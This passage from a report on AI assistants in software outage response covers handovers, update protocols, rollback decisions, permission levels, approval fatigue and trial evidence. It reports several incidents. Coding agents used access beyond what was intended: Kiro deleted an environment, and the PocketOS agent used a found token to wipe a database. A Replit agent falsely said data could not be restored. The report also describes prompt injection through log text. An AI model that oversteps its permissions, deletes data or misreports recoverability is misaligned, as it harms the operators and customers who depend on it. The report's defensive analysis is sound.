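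The start-up Vibranium Labs said in a comment under Hochstein's post that it was building AI incident management, including support for coordination and common ground. In August 2026, Long was still hoping for a tool to help incident commanders, one that could work out which expert to page or who had been on an incident so long that they needed a break. NeuBird's agent, launched in December, is meant to act as incident commander. The comment and the launch are not evidence that either product keeps responders better informed. A company could check this in a drill by stopping the responders at intervals and asking them which explanations were still open and who was testing them.

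### The effort of judging what an assistant writes

People who know each other's work can communicate a lot in a few words. Klein and colleagues describe a senior anaesthetist who returned to an operating room, glanced at the monitors and remarked that the patient's heart was beating fast. The junior doctor replied that this was better than a slow one, which corrected the senior doctor's understanding of what had happened. The heart had first slowed down, and the fast rate was a temporary effect of the treatment.

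A responder couldn't infer as much from an assistant's short remark as from a colleague's. When somebody asked whether people also need second-guessing, Allspaw agreed that responders evaluate what their colleagues say. How much they question it depends on their past experience with the person, what that person has said earlier in the incident, and how they explain their reasoning. Long added that responders give more weight to an engineer with five years at the company than to a new hire, and more to a quiet person who speaks only when sure than to someone who is "often wrong, never in doubt". She usually puts AI in that last group.

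Long briefs add to the effort. At 250 words a minute, ten responders who each read a 500-word brief spend a combined 20 minutes reading before anyone has checked a claim. Klein, Woods and colleagues made limiting such effort one of their ten challenges, and language models tend to fail it by default. Long's comparison of AI's "wall of text" with a colleague's terse remark comes from experience, not measurement, but the reading-time calculation supports it.

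Shortening the brief could make things worse if it removes the evidence. Responders need something to replace the cues that Allspaw listed. The team can record how often each kind of claim, such as Claude's diagnosis of a capacity problem, has proved right. The assistant can link each new claim to the query behind it and leave withdrawn claims visible in the channel, so that a responder who sees that it has withdrawn two explanations in the past half hour will know to check the third.

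### Summaries and shift handovers

Palcuie is sceptical about Claude's diagnoses but recommends it for shift handovers, calling them "probably the single most uncomplicated win". Anthropic's London engineers hand over to the American West Coast at 6 p.m. Instead of reading 200 or 400 messages from the London day, the incoming engineer can read a one-paragraph summary from Claude with links to the discussions. This works only if the outgoing engineer has been writing down their thinking in a channel all day.

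Hochstein's objection is weaker for handovers. A handover happens at a known time, when the reader wants the summary and the person who did the work is still around to correct it. He agrees that an assistant is extremely useful to someone who has just joined an incident. He is concerned about people already working on it who don't know that their information is old.

Shuttle controllers' shifts overlapped by an hour, but briefing one another took only part of it. Ohio State University's *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control* (1998) describes how incoming controllers first read the logs and then spent about five minutes asking their colleagues open questions such as "What's going on?". Computers of that time would have struggled to answer such questions. A language model can answer them quite well, but it may lack the information that Woods thought a computer would leave out, such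 as the fact that something odd had happened and nobody knew why. Engineers may mention such doubts in conversation without ever typing them.

In *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (2001), Patterson and Woods describe sixteen handovers they observed during the STS-76 shuttle mission. They stress that an update relies heavily on what the incoming person already knows, and show that a missed update can leave a controller unprepared. The assistant therefore needs to know who will read its summary, because one paragraph may be plenty for an engineer who was on call yesterday and far too little for one who is back from two weeks' holiday.

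Handovers are also a chance to catch mistakes. Woods noted that incoming controllers discovered errors from the previous shift and made some of their own. If a summary presents the outgoing team's theory as established, the next shift is less likely to question it. Palcuie has seen unchecked documents spread through a company and people lose track of what is true. For written incident reviews, Palcuie's team tells Claude to insert a "todo for a human" wherever it is unsure, and nobody treats the review as official until people have dealt with every one. The same markers would work in a handover.

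The best arrangement is probably to let the summary replace most of the log reading and keep the five minutes of questions. Palcuie's recommendation is the judgement of one engineer at the company that makes the model, and it doesn't include a count of how often the summaries were wrong. The questions take little time and would catch some errors in the summary.

### A protocol for the incident channel

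An assistant should post a short update in the main channel whenever its leading explanation changes. This invented example uses the lost cache from earlier:

> **Assistant update, 14:32** The errors probably come from a lost cache, not from a shortage of servers. The cache-hit rate fell from 92% to 35% at 14:19, while customer requests stayed level (links to both queries). I've ruled out the 13:50 release because servers still on the old version show the same errors. I haven't checked the Frankfurt servers because I don't have access. I'm reading the cache servers' restart logs until about 14:36 and have made no changes. This update expires at 14:42, or as soon as anyone restarts, adds or removes a server.

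The expiry time keeps responders from relying on a stale summary. At 14:42 the assistant runs the same queries again and either renews the claim or withdraws it. If it posts nothing, perhaps because it has crashed, responders should treat the claim as withdrawn. Ten minutes is a guess at a reasonable limit, and a team discarding explanations as fast as Maguire's would need a shorter one. The assistant posts its other findings in a thread.

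The incident commander should name one responder to handle these updates and reply with what they will do as a result, for example "checking what emptied the cache, not adding servers". This reply shows that the responder has read and understood the update, which a thumbs-up does not.

The assistant depends on people for whatever the telemetry and the channel don't contain. They should tell it:

- every change to the system, just before they make it
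- anything relevant they learn on a call or in a side channel
- which explanations they have dropped, and on what evidence
- any change of aim, such as from finding the cause to keeping the remaining servers alive

Responders should also say what a request is for. Klein once asked his production associate to send a colleague the presentation from an earlier talk. She sent the slides but not the exercise handouts, which he had also wanted. Klein and colleagues doubt that having her repeat the request would have helped much, because she had no reason to think she had misunderstood it. Telling her that the colleague was going to run the same session would have been better. Similarly, "find out whether more servers would help" is a better request than "check capacity", because an assistant that has been told the purpose has a reason to look at the cache as well.

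Telling the assistant everything conflicts with the advice to get a second opinion from a session that hasn't seen the team's theory, so the team can keep two sessions. The one that writes the updates gets all of this information, and the one that checks the diagnosis gets only the alert and the list of changes. Nobody has tested this protocol in a live outage, so a team should try it in a drill first and remove any line the responders never use.

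## Choosing a fix, and taking over when the assistant fails

A team with a leading explanation has to decide whether to act on it or keep checking. Customers stay offline while the team checks, and some fixes are faster than the diagnosis. If Claude suggests rolling back a release (restoring the previous version) and rollbacks are easy at the company, Palcuie would just do it and see whether the errors fall.

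### When to roll back before the diagnosis is finished

Rolling back a release before diagnosing the fault can shorten an outage. In a hypothetical case, errors begin soon after a release, and a rollback takes 5 minutes. Diagnosing the fault first would take 20 minutes and applying the right fix another 5, so the outage would last 25 minutes.

If the team rolls back first and the release is at fault, the outage lasts 5 minutes. If the release is not at fault, the team has lost 5 minutes and still needs the other 25. With *p* as the chance that the release is at fault, the expected outage is

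5*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 25*p* minutes.

That is less than 25 minutes whenever *p* is above 20%. The threshold is the time the attempt takes divided by the time the alternative takes, here 5/25. Switching off a feature flag in one minute would be worth trying if *p* were above 4%, while a 20-minute rollback would be worth trying only if *p* were above 80%.

If the rollback has a 30% chance of working, trying it shortens the expected outage by only 2.5 minutes, to 22.5 minutes. The team should still try it, unless the risk of damage outweighs that gain. If a harmful side effect would add 60 minutes, a probability of about 4% cancels the gain. At a 70% chance of working, the gain is 12.5 minutes, and the side effect would need a probability of about 21% to cancel it. So the team has to be surer that the rollback is safe when the evidence against the release is weaker.

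If an assistant or a second responder keeps diagnosing during the rollback, a failed attempt adds no time to the outage, and the expected outage at 30% drops to 19 minutes. This assumes that the rollback doesn't destroy evidence, so somebody should first save whatever a restart would erase, such as the contents of the program's memory.

Rollbacks are also getting riskier. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe Google's approach in *AI in SRE*. They explain that when AI writes much of the code and dozens of changes go out in quick succession, restoring an old version can remove bug fixes and security patches made since. They would rather switch off only the faulty code with a feature flag, or have AI write a targeted patch. But a new patch carries its own risk because, unlike the old version, it has never run in production.

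In November 2026, several large American banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency suffered outages. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched patches for software flaws that AI had found. When the faulty release is a security patch, rolling it back restores service but also brings back a flaw that attackers may know about. The calculation above omits this risk because it counts only minutes of outage.

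### How far a fix confirms the diagnosis

Applying a fix that the team can undo also tests the explanation behind it. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the engineer Sachin Malhotra describes a night when about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude found that they had disappeared when a feature flag was switched on that morning, and that it would be safe to switch the flag off again. A colleague did, and three minutes later Claude reported that the rules skipping the tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal. Checking the rules too made this a better test, because an error rate can recover for other reasons. The fault was in the system that checks engineers' code, so less was at stake than in a customer outage.

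A rollback can appear to fix an outage that the release didn't cause. Rolling back restarts the program, which can clear an unrelated fault, such as a slow build-up in memory use. Some failures also come and go. Bluesky's site worked for about half an hour at a time between crashes, so a rollback at the right moment would have seemed to fix the problem until the next crash.

A correct fix can also seem to fail. If the team at Bluesky had removed the oversized batches, Linux would still have held the used ports for about a minute. Responders should say in their written prediction when the fix should take effect, and make one change at a time. If the service can tolerate it, they can roll back half the servers and compare the two halves to see whether the old version helped or the service was recovering anyway. They should restart the other half too, so that the restart doesn't explain any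 difference between them.

### What the assistant may do

A team can give an assistant four kinds of permission, which fit roughly into the autonomy levels that Google uses.

| Permission | Who approves the action | Who carries it out | Google's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | A person | A person | L1 |
| Propose a fix | A person | A person | L1 |
| Act with approval | A person | The assistant | L2 |
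| Act alone within limits | The assistant | The assistant | L3 |

A read-only assistant reports what it found. An assistant that proposes fixes also drafts the command or code change, and a tired engineer may run the command as drafted. Google also defines a level called L4, at which the assistant would plan several steps and change course when one failed, even in incidents that no procedure covers. A team can set permissions separately for each action, as the developers of the Kiro triage agent do.

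#### Google's AI Operator and Actus

Google splits the work between two programs. AI Operator investigates and chooses a mitigation, and Actus decides whether to allow it and, if so, carries it out. AI Operator can't run commands directly on the live system.

To drain a cell, for example, which means to stop sending traffic to one group of servers, AI Operator submits a request to Actus, which fills in the details and produces a concrete plan. Actus then does a dry run, which predicts the plan's effects without changing anything. It also confirms that the action relates to an open incident, looks for other actions in progress, and checks that the remaining servers can handle the traffic.

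AI Operator may act alone (L3) in minor incidents, but critical operations need a person's approval. If the risk score is high or the live system looks abnormal, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer. After the action, Actus checks whether the change went through, and AI Operator waits for a set time to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, AI Operator starts a new investigation. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent's actions, block new ones, or revoke L3 across the company.

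To reach L3 for each kind of incident, an agent has to match mitigations that human experts have confirmed. "Roll back" counts as correct only if the agent names the right program and version.

The safety checks in this design are ordinary software with fixed rules, so fatigue doesn't affect them, and they apply equally to a person's request. But the checks that Papapanagiotou and colleagues list test whether an action is safe to carry out, not whether the diagnosis is right. Draining a healthy cell because of a wrong diagnosis could pass every check and leave the outage unresolved. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Google publishes no figure for how often its mitigations worked or did harm. The time savings Google does publish come from tools that leave the decision to people.

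#### The case for read-only access

Beth Adele Long, who favours read-only access during incidents, considered an exception for trivial or low-risk cases. Salter reports that she decided against it because write access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous.

Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the opposite view, wants AI agents to be the first responders. They would fix what they can and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already gathered. In his reply, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein expects such agents to succeed in many cases. But he worries about complex incidents in which an agent doesn't recognise that it can't handle the problem, tries several fixes, and makes things worse before anybody is called. People would then have to separate the original fault from the effects of everything the agent did. He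 can even imagine them fighting agents that keep repeating failed repairs.

Attackers are another reason for caution, because logs often contain text from outsiders, such as web addresses or user names. Budichenko's conference slides, *AI Agents for Incident Response*, describe how an attacker could plant an instruction in that text, which an assistant might carry out while investigating. Read-only access limits the damage, but the assistant could still leak secrets it can read.

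Read-only access slows the response, because somebody has to wake up, read and type. When a fault recurs every week and its fix is easy to undo, that delay adds little safety, and Tane's argument is strong. Hochstein's argument is stronger for an unfamiliar outage, where the diagnosis is most likely to be wrong. A company without anything like Actus should probably let its assistant only propose fixes. A company that has built such checks can allow actions one by one, starting with those it can undo in a minute.

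### Two outages that followed an agent's action

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, went down in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes. According to The Standard's summary of that report, Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times about two such outages, which The Stack quotes the employee as calling "small but entirely foreseeable", in which engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening.

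Amazon rejects this account and blames user error. It says that somebody had misconfigured a role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says that the interruption was brief and that no customer enquired about it, and calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports that Amazon considered the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production.

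The two sides differ mostly over what counts as the cause. Overly broad permissions made the deletion possible, and according to the newspaper, the agent chose to delete the environment. Amazon's statement doesn't give the length of the interruption or describe what Kiro did. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but neither account establishes whether one would have chosen to.

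The other case is better documented. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses, lost its production database. The founder, Jer Crane, said the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the database and its backups with one call to the cloud host Railway, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours.

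*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's side. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token covered the whole account, partly because Railway's set-up process made the broadest token the easiest to create. Anyone who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately. The backups also disappeared from view. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface. The OECD's entry, whose summary is AI-generated, mentions significant data loss, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and the customer has all its data back.

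A diagnostic assistant could find a forgotten token the same way the PocketOS agent did, although that agent was not responding to an outage. In both cases the agent had access that nobody had meant to give it. Google's rule is to give each agent its own identity and grant it access only when a task needs it. Malhotra's separate agent for gradual releases instead works with Malhotra's own permissions. A team that believes its assistant is read-only can test this by having it attempt a harmless change, such as adding a label to a test server, and confirming that the system refuses.

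### Why an approval can become a formality

An approval protects a system only if the person reads what they are approving. People who see too many requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and they concern coding, not outages. Users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests, which alone proves little because most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

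An automatic check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more. Anthropic had an interest in this result. The testers had less to lose than an engineer whose own service is down, but they also weren't working in the middle of the night. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

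Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests for approval. Many of the plan rejections may be a matter of taste, but they suggest that people read the plans. During an outage, an assistant should therefore ask for approval once, for the whole mitigation, rather than for each step. It shouldn't need approval for queries that only read data.

Careful reading is not enough if the request leaves out the consequences. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that whoever approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. A tired engineer can't investigate all of those either, but a minute is enough for four questions:

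- Which system, region and machines will this change? The answer should come from the command or the dry run, because the assistant's summary may describe what it meant to do.
- How do we undo it, and how long does that take?
- If it removes servers or moves traffic, can the rest carry the load?
- Which metric should improve, and by when?

If there is no clear answer to either of the first two questions, the engineer should wake a colleague before approving the change. The engineer should not rely only on the assistant's claim about whether a change can be undone. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted data from a production database and told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). A responder who believed such a claim could prolong an outage by hours. These questions are a judgement based on the cases above,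 and nobody has tested them in a live incident.

### Taking over from a lost assistant

A lost assistant often goes on producing fluent reports, so responders have to judge it by what it does. Several signs are visible in the channel or in its list of queries:

- It announces the same plan again. Riddell and colleagues describe consecutive replies that open with nearly the same list of checks and add little, typically after a reply has been cut short.
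- It finds a useful result and gives it little weight, or goes on investigating as if an established fact were still open. *Cloud-OpsBench* documents both.
- Its reports contain more speculation than query results.
- It has moved on to low-priority alerts or widened the investigation without a reason, two of the "rabbit holes" on Budichenko's slides.
- It tries a second fix without explaining why the first one failed.

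The last sign is the most urgent, because each attempt changes the system. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes does more damage. Fixed limits help because they don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. Claude Code, for instance, returns to manual approvals after its automatic check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. In a live outage, it is reasonable to end an assistant's permission to act alone after one failed mitigation, while leaving it read access.

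The person who takes over should first pause the assistant or revoke its access, because typing "stop" in the chat is not reliable enough. Next, they need to find out which of its actions are still running, because leaving traffic half-moved can be worse than finishing the move or undoing it. They can then return to the diagnosis, treating the assistant's changes as possible causes of some symptoms.

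When AI Operator can't resolve an incident, it posts a summary of its investigation in Google's incident tool so that an engineer doesn't have to start again. If an outage is getting worse, the engineer needs to know what the assistant changed before reading its reasoning. A good takeover note therefore starts with every change the assistant made, when it made it, whether it is still in effect and how to undo it. It then lists any actions still running or scheduled, the explanations the assistant ruled out and the queries it used to do so, and the systems it couldn't reach.

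The list of changes should come from the logs of the systems that carried them out, since an assistant can misreport its actions. This works only if the assistant has its own identity, because if it borrows an engineer's, the logs will show the engineer's name. The assistant also has to update the note after every action, because it can't write one after it has crashed.

### Working without the assistant

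An assistant depends on a model provider, a cloud, a sign-in service, a chat program and the company's telemetry, and the outage it is supposed to diagnose may affect any of them. The model can also fail by itself, and Palcuie's job includes repairing Claude without its help. On 1 June 2026, a fault affected both Claude Code and the interface that companies use to reach Claude. Anthropic announced that it had identified the problem, and about an hour later that the problem was over, according to its *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026).

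Some dependencies become apparent only during an outage. The company incident.io, which sells software for managing incidents, runs on Google's cloud. Its on-call notifications were still disrupted when part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, because some of its suppliers relied on Amazon (*Service disruption on October 20, 2025*, 2025). According to a summary by Plushcap, the outage also affected the company's AI note-taker.

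Akamai, which itself sells cloud services, writes that during the same outage tools were unreachable or showed stale data. Written procedures for switching to a backup assumed access to Amazon interfaces that were down. Stale data may be more dangerous, since an assistant can report an old graph as the present state. Responders should check the time of the newest data point before trusting the graph or the assistant.

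A second assistant from another vendor helps only if the same failure doesn't take down both. In June 2025, a failure at Google Cloud also took down several Cloudflare services for almost two and a half hours, because one of Cloudflare's storage systems relied on outside storage that failed in the same incident. Info-Tech Research Group uses the case to show that systems from different vendors aren't necessarily independent.

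A team should therefore keep a short document somewhere that doesn't depend on its own service or its usual cloud. The document should include the queries behind the main alerts, the rollback commands, phone numbers, and an emergency way to sign in. Responders can then gather by hand the evidence they would have asked the assistant for in the first minutes.

Engineers working without the assistant will be slower, which changes when a quick fix is worth trying. If losing the assistant lengthens the diagnosis in the rollback example from 20 minutes to 40, the alternative to a rollback takes 45 minutes instead of 25. The 5-minute rollback is then worth trying once the chance that the release is at fault exceeds 11%, so a team without its assistant should be more willing to try a safe rollback early.

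## Measuring whether an assistant helps or harms diagnosis

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which engineers diagnose software outages with and without an AI assistant, so the last rollback example uses an invented figure for the delay from losing the assistant. Benchmarks score the assistant alone, and company figures mostly come from live incidents in which engineers chose when to use it. The controlled evidence on joint performance, meaning how well people and an assistant do together, comes from other kinds of work, such as nursing and IT administration.

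### Nurses with good and bad predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. A good rating was high for an emergency patient and low for any other. There were four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, AI annotations highlighting relevant data in the patient's vital signs, and both together.

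When the predictions were most correct, the nurses did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker.

The article doesn't explain how the researchers turned ratings into percentages, and "120% worse" could mean at least two things. The nurses' errors may have more than doubled, or their ratings may have reversed, so that they worried more about the wrong patients. Either way, the percentages are not the share of patients the nurses misjudged.

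The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses without AI found easy. Its wrong predictions misled nurses into rating emergencies as non-emergencies and the reverse. The nurses couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong, but Morey and colleagues found no sign that they had stopped trying or had knowingly left the decision to it.

Unlike engineers in an outage, the nurses worked on historical cases, so they couldn't try a treatment and watch what happened. Nearly all of them were students. The tool gave a number, whereas a language model gives reasons and answers questions, which could expose a mistake or make it more convincing. The result for annotations alone may be the most useful one for an outage team. The closest equivalent to those annotations is a brief that shows the unusual graphs without naming a cause. It would probably help less than a brief that names one when the assistant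 is right, and do less harm when it is wrong.

### When gains and losses cancel

The nurse figures allow a rough calculation of how often an AI has to be right to be worth having. Suppose that a share *h* of cases is of the most helpful kind and all the others are of the most misleading kind. With the smaller gain and the smaller loss, the two cancel when

53*h* = 96(1 − *h*), so *h* = 96/149, or about 64%.

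The larger gain and larger loss give 120/187, also about 64%. Pairing the smaller gain with the larger loss gives 69%, and pairing the larger gain with the smaller loss gives 59%.

An assistant that finds the cause in three out of four benchmark cases may still not help in real outages, because the 64% comes from a simplified calculation. Its percentages come from the two extremes, while many real predictions fall somewhere in between. It also counts a needless worry and a missed emergency as equally bad. And it assumes that wrong answers are equally likely in every case, whereas an assistant is probably wrong most often in unfamiliar outages, which also tend to last longest. The 64% illustrates the method, and no team should use it as a target.

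A team with its own data can calculate the assistant's break-even accuracy from the minutes of outage that right diagnoses save and wrong ones add. If a right diagnosis saves 10 minutes and a wrong one adds 30, the assistant has to be right 75% of the time to break even. If responders learn to spot its mistakes sooner, so that a wrong diagnosis adds only 10 minutes, 50% is enough. Faster recovery from bad advice can therefore reduce outage time as much as a large improvement in the assistant's accuracy.

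### IT administrators with Microsoft's assistants

Microsoft's trials are much more favourable to AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) gave 181 freelancers access to the simulated systems of a small organisation. They answered questions such as which access policies had caused failed sign-ins on a certain date, and which might explain a problem with a user's device. About half, chosen at random, could also use Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for this kind of work.

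The Copilot group scored 6.97 out of 11, 35% more than the control group's 5.18. Bono and Xu estimate that Copilot cut the time needed for a given level of accuracy by 30%. The gain was largest when people had to write their own answer, where the Copilot group scored 1.66 out of 3 and the control group 0.67. In device troubleshooting, the part closest to diagnosing an outage, the scores were 2.47 and 1.97 out of 3.

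The troubleshooting questions listed possible answers, while a responder in a live outage has to think of the cause before testing it. The data also stayed the same while people worked. A language model graded the written answers by counting key facts, so a participant could score well by pasting in Copilot's text without understanding it. However, a quarter of the control group said they had used another AI tool, which probably made Copilot's advantage look smaller than it was.

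About half of the participants had managed devices for less than a year, and their results may not carry over to experienced engineers. Bono and Xu cite an earlier trial on investigating security incidents, in which Copilot improved the quality of novices' work by 35% but professionals' by only 7%. In their own trial, less experienced people also seemed to gain more, but the difference could have been due to chance.

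*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) describes a test of an AI agent with 162 administrators, most of whom reported more than three years' experience. Those with the agent were 48% more accurate than those without it. They worked for about 40 minutes on average, compared with 62 for the other group, a saving of 35%. The estimated saving at equal accuracy was 43%.

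On the hardest task, finding which standard security policies were missing, the score tripled from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 1, but the assisted administrators still did badly. None of the four tasks involved working out why something had broken, and Bono and colleagues did not measure whether people relied on the agent too much.

These trials don't contradict the nurse experiment. Their headline figures average the assistant's right and wrong output together. If the assistant is usually right, the average can rise a lot even though people do worse whenever it is wrong.

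### Security analysts and control rooms

The available studies of security analysts, who investigate real incidents, cover only parts of their work. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) involved 18 of Google's analysts and 50 closed incidents. The task was to write the final summary after the investigation was over. In 211 comparisons, analysts preferred a colleague's summary to one by the model Gemini 1.5 Flash 61% of the time, and they noted factual errors in the model's version in 42% of cases.

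The results were better when analysts edited the model's draft. Two analysts who had taken no part in the earlier stages preferred the edited version in 77% of comparisons and the original in 11%. This may slightly overstate the AI's benefit, since people wrote the originals during ordinary work and the edited ones for a study. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the group was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. One analyst said that when the model made things up, checking its draft took longer than starting again. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes.

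*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant in daily use at a university's security centre. Six analysts brought 108 alerts to it. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their closing reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. The assistant labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 had the same trigger, a kind of network tunnel that students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this was common, but the assistant had no way to look it up.

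In seven tickets, the assistant reported an attack and the analyst decided there was none. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgement. No independent reviewer checked the answers, so the 67% measures how often the assistant and the analysts agreed, which could be higher or lower than the assistant's accuracy. The most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, but that estimate compares recorded times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

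In control-room experiments, unlike the other studies, the process keeps changing while people diagnose it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of operators had a panel that named the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm went off, while the other group worked through the procedures without it.

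*Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared two groups of operators who had prioritised alarms and digital procedures, one of which also had AI decision support. The group with AI support reacted faster in two scenarios and was more accurate in one of them. In the complex scenario, it acknowledged more alarms but otherwise did no better. If software outages follow the same pattern, an assistant will help least in complex incidents, where responders most need help, but this is a single experiment.

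The gain may be more dependable when the assistant only fetches evidence. *PromCopilot* (2025) tested a tool that writes queries for Prometheus, a monitoring system. Experienced engineers took an average of 102 seconds per question with it, about a quarter of their time with other tools. The pilot used only ten questions, and finding the right metric is a small part of a diagnosis. Still, using the tool for several queries could save a responder many minutes, and a query is easier to check than a claim about the cause.

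### Live incidents with and without an assistant

*Diviner* (2026) describes an assistant for diagnosing faults in large-scale infrastructure and provides the closest evidence on actual responders. Across several thousand incidents, the median time from detecting a problem to mitigating it was about a third as long when someone used Diviner as when nobody did.

That comparison could be misleading because people decided when to use the assistant. A second analysis compared groups of incidents before and after Diviner had skills and workflows written for their field. The time fell by about 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 58%. Without this customisation, it fell by 0% to 10%.

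The simplest explanation is that local knowledge makes an assistant much more useful, which fits the effect of runbooks and context files on ARGUS. But a team that customises an assistant may also be improving its monitoring and procedures, which would shorten incidents even without AI. *Diviner* warns that staffing, the mix of incidents and monitoring quality could explain some of the difference. Estimated engineering effort before mitigation fell by only 15%, so much of the time saved may have been time spent waiting.

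Statistical adjustment helps with such problems but can't remove them. Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, compared 378 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with similar ones that hadn't. In the main analysis, which left out organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents, adopters' chance of having to reopen a security incident fell by 68%. With those organisations included, the reduction was 19% and could have been due to chance. Every version of the analysis found a reduction, but its size depended heavily on which organisations were included.

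### Company claims of faster resolution

Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) makes one of the clearest claims that an assistant speeds up diagnosis. An AI-written database query passed tests and a review, then overloaded the company's production databases. The on-call engineers looked through dashboards and logs while Grafana's assistant investigated separately in the background. The assistant found the cause in 8 minutes, and the engineers took 28.

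The assistant reached a correct diagnosis 20 minutes before the engineers, which could have been valuable. But they worked separately, so the incident doesn't show what would have happened if the engineers had read the assistant's report. They would have needed time to notice it, check it and decide whether to act. Grafana Labs labels its chart "incident response times", but the figures are times to find the cause. The engineers were also reverting releases and restarting servers, and Grafana doesn't report when service recovered. Grafana also chose this incident after seeing the result, for a post announcing that customers could try the product.

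Other claims have similar problems. Datadog advertises that its assistant reduces time to resolution "by up to 95%". That figure describes the best case, so a single incident could make the claim true. In an experiment at the Bank of Queensland, Microsoft found that analysts with Copilot determined a root cause 51.8% faster. The comparison was controlled, but it covered a small group of bank analysts and did not involve software outages.

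*OpsAgent* (2025) reports that an incident at Lenovo used to take three engineers about two and a half hours to resolve, compared with 126 seconds for the agent. The agent's figure appears to cover only diagnosis, which is one part of resolving an incident. Roughly 70% of the incidents were routine, such as full disks, and the agent diagnosed those in 30 seconds on average. If 126 seconds is the average for all incidents, the other 30% must have averaged nearly six minutes, and few incidents may have taken close to 126 seconds.

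*Bian Que* (2026) reports that average time to resolution fell by more than half between the month before an assistant was introduced and the six months after. In the same period, the share of alerts that needed no action fell from 80% to 15%, partly because the system also stopped unstable releases before they caused trouble. The engineers were therefore handling different alerts after the change, and without a comparison group, it isn't possible to tell how much of the faster resolution came from better diagnosis.

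### Why average time to resolution misleads

Even an accurate average can hide harm. In this invented example, a company has 100 incidents in the year before it adopts an assistant and 100 in the year after:

| Kind of incident | Number | Minutes each, before | Minutes each, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 20 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 120 | 150 |
| Average of all 100 | | 40 | 36.4 |
| Median of all 100 | | 20 | 8 |

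The average has fallen by 9%, and the company could truthfully announce that the median has fallen by 60%. But each of the 20 worst outages now lasts half an hour longer. If those outages affect the most customers, customers are worse off.

The average can also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. One 30-hour outage, as long as the one at PocketOS, would raise the average of 50 other incidents from 40 minutes to about 75, and a year without such an outage would look like a great improvement. A company can also shorten its times by closing incidents too early, which is a good reason to count reopened ones. The average also counts every minute equally, although ten minutes with the whole site down usually matter more than an hour in which one report loads slowly.

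A company that wants to use its own records should at least separate familiar from unfamiliar incidents and show the longest incidents individually. It should also record when the assistant gave its diagnosis, when the responders accepted it and when service recovered. Without these times, a fast diagnosis that sat unread for 15 minutes looks the same as a slow one.

### Feeling faster and being faster

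Engineers' own estimates of whether an assistant saves them time can be badly wrong. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset of them. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

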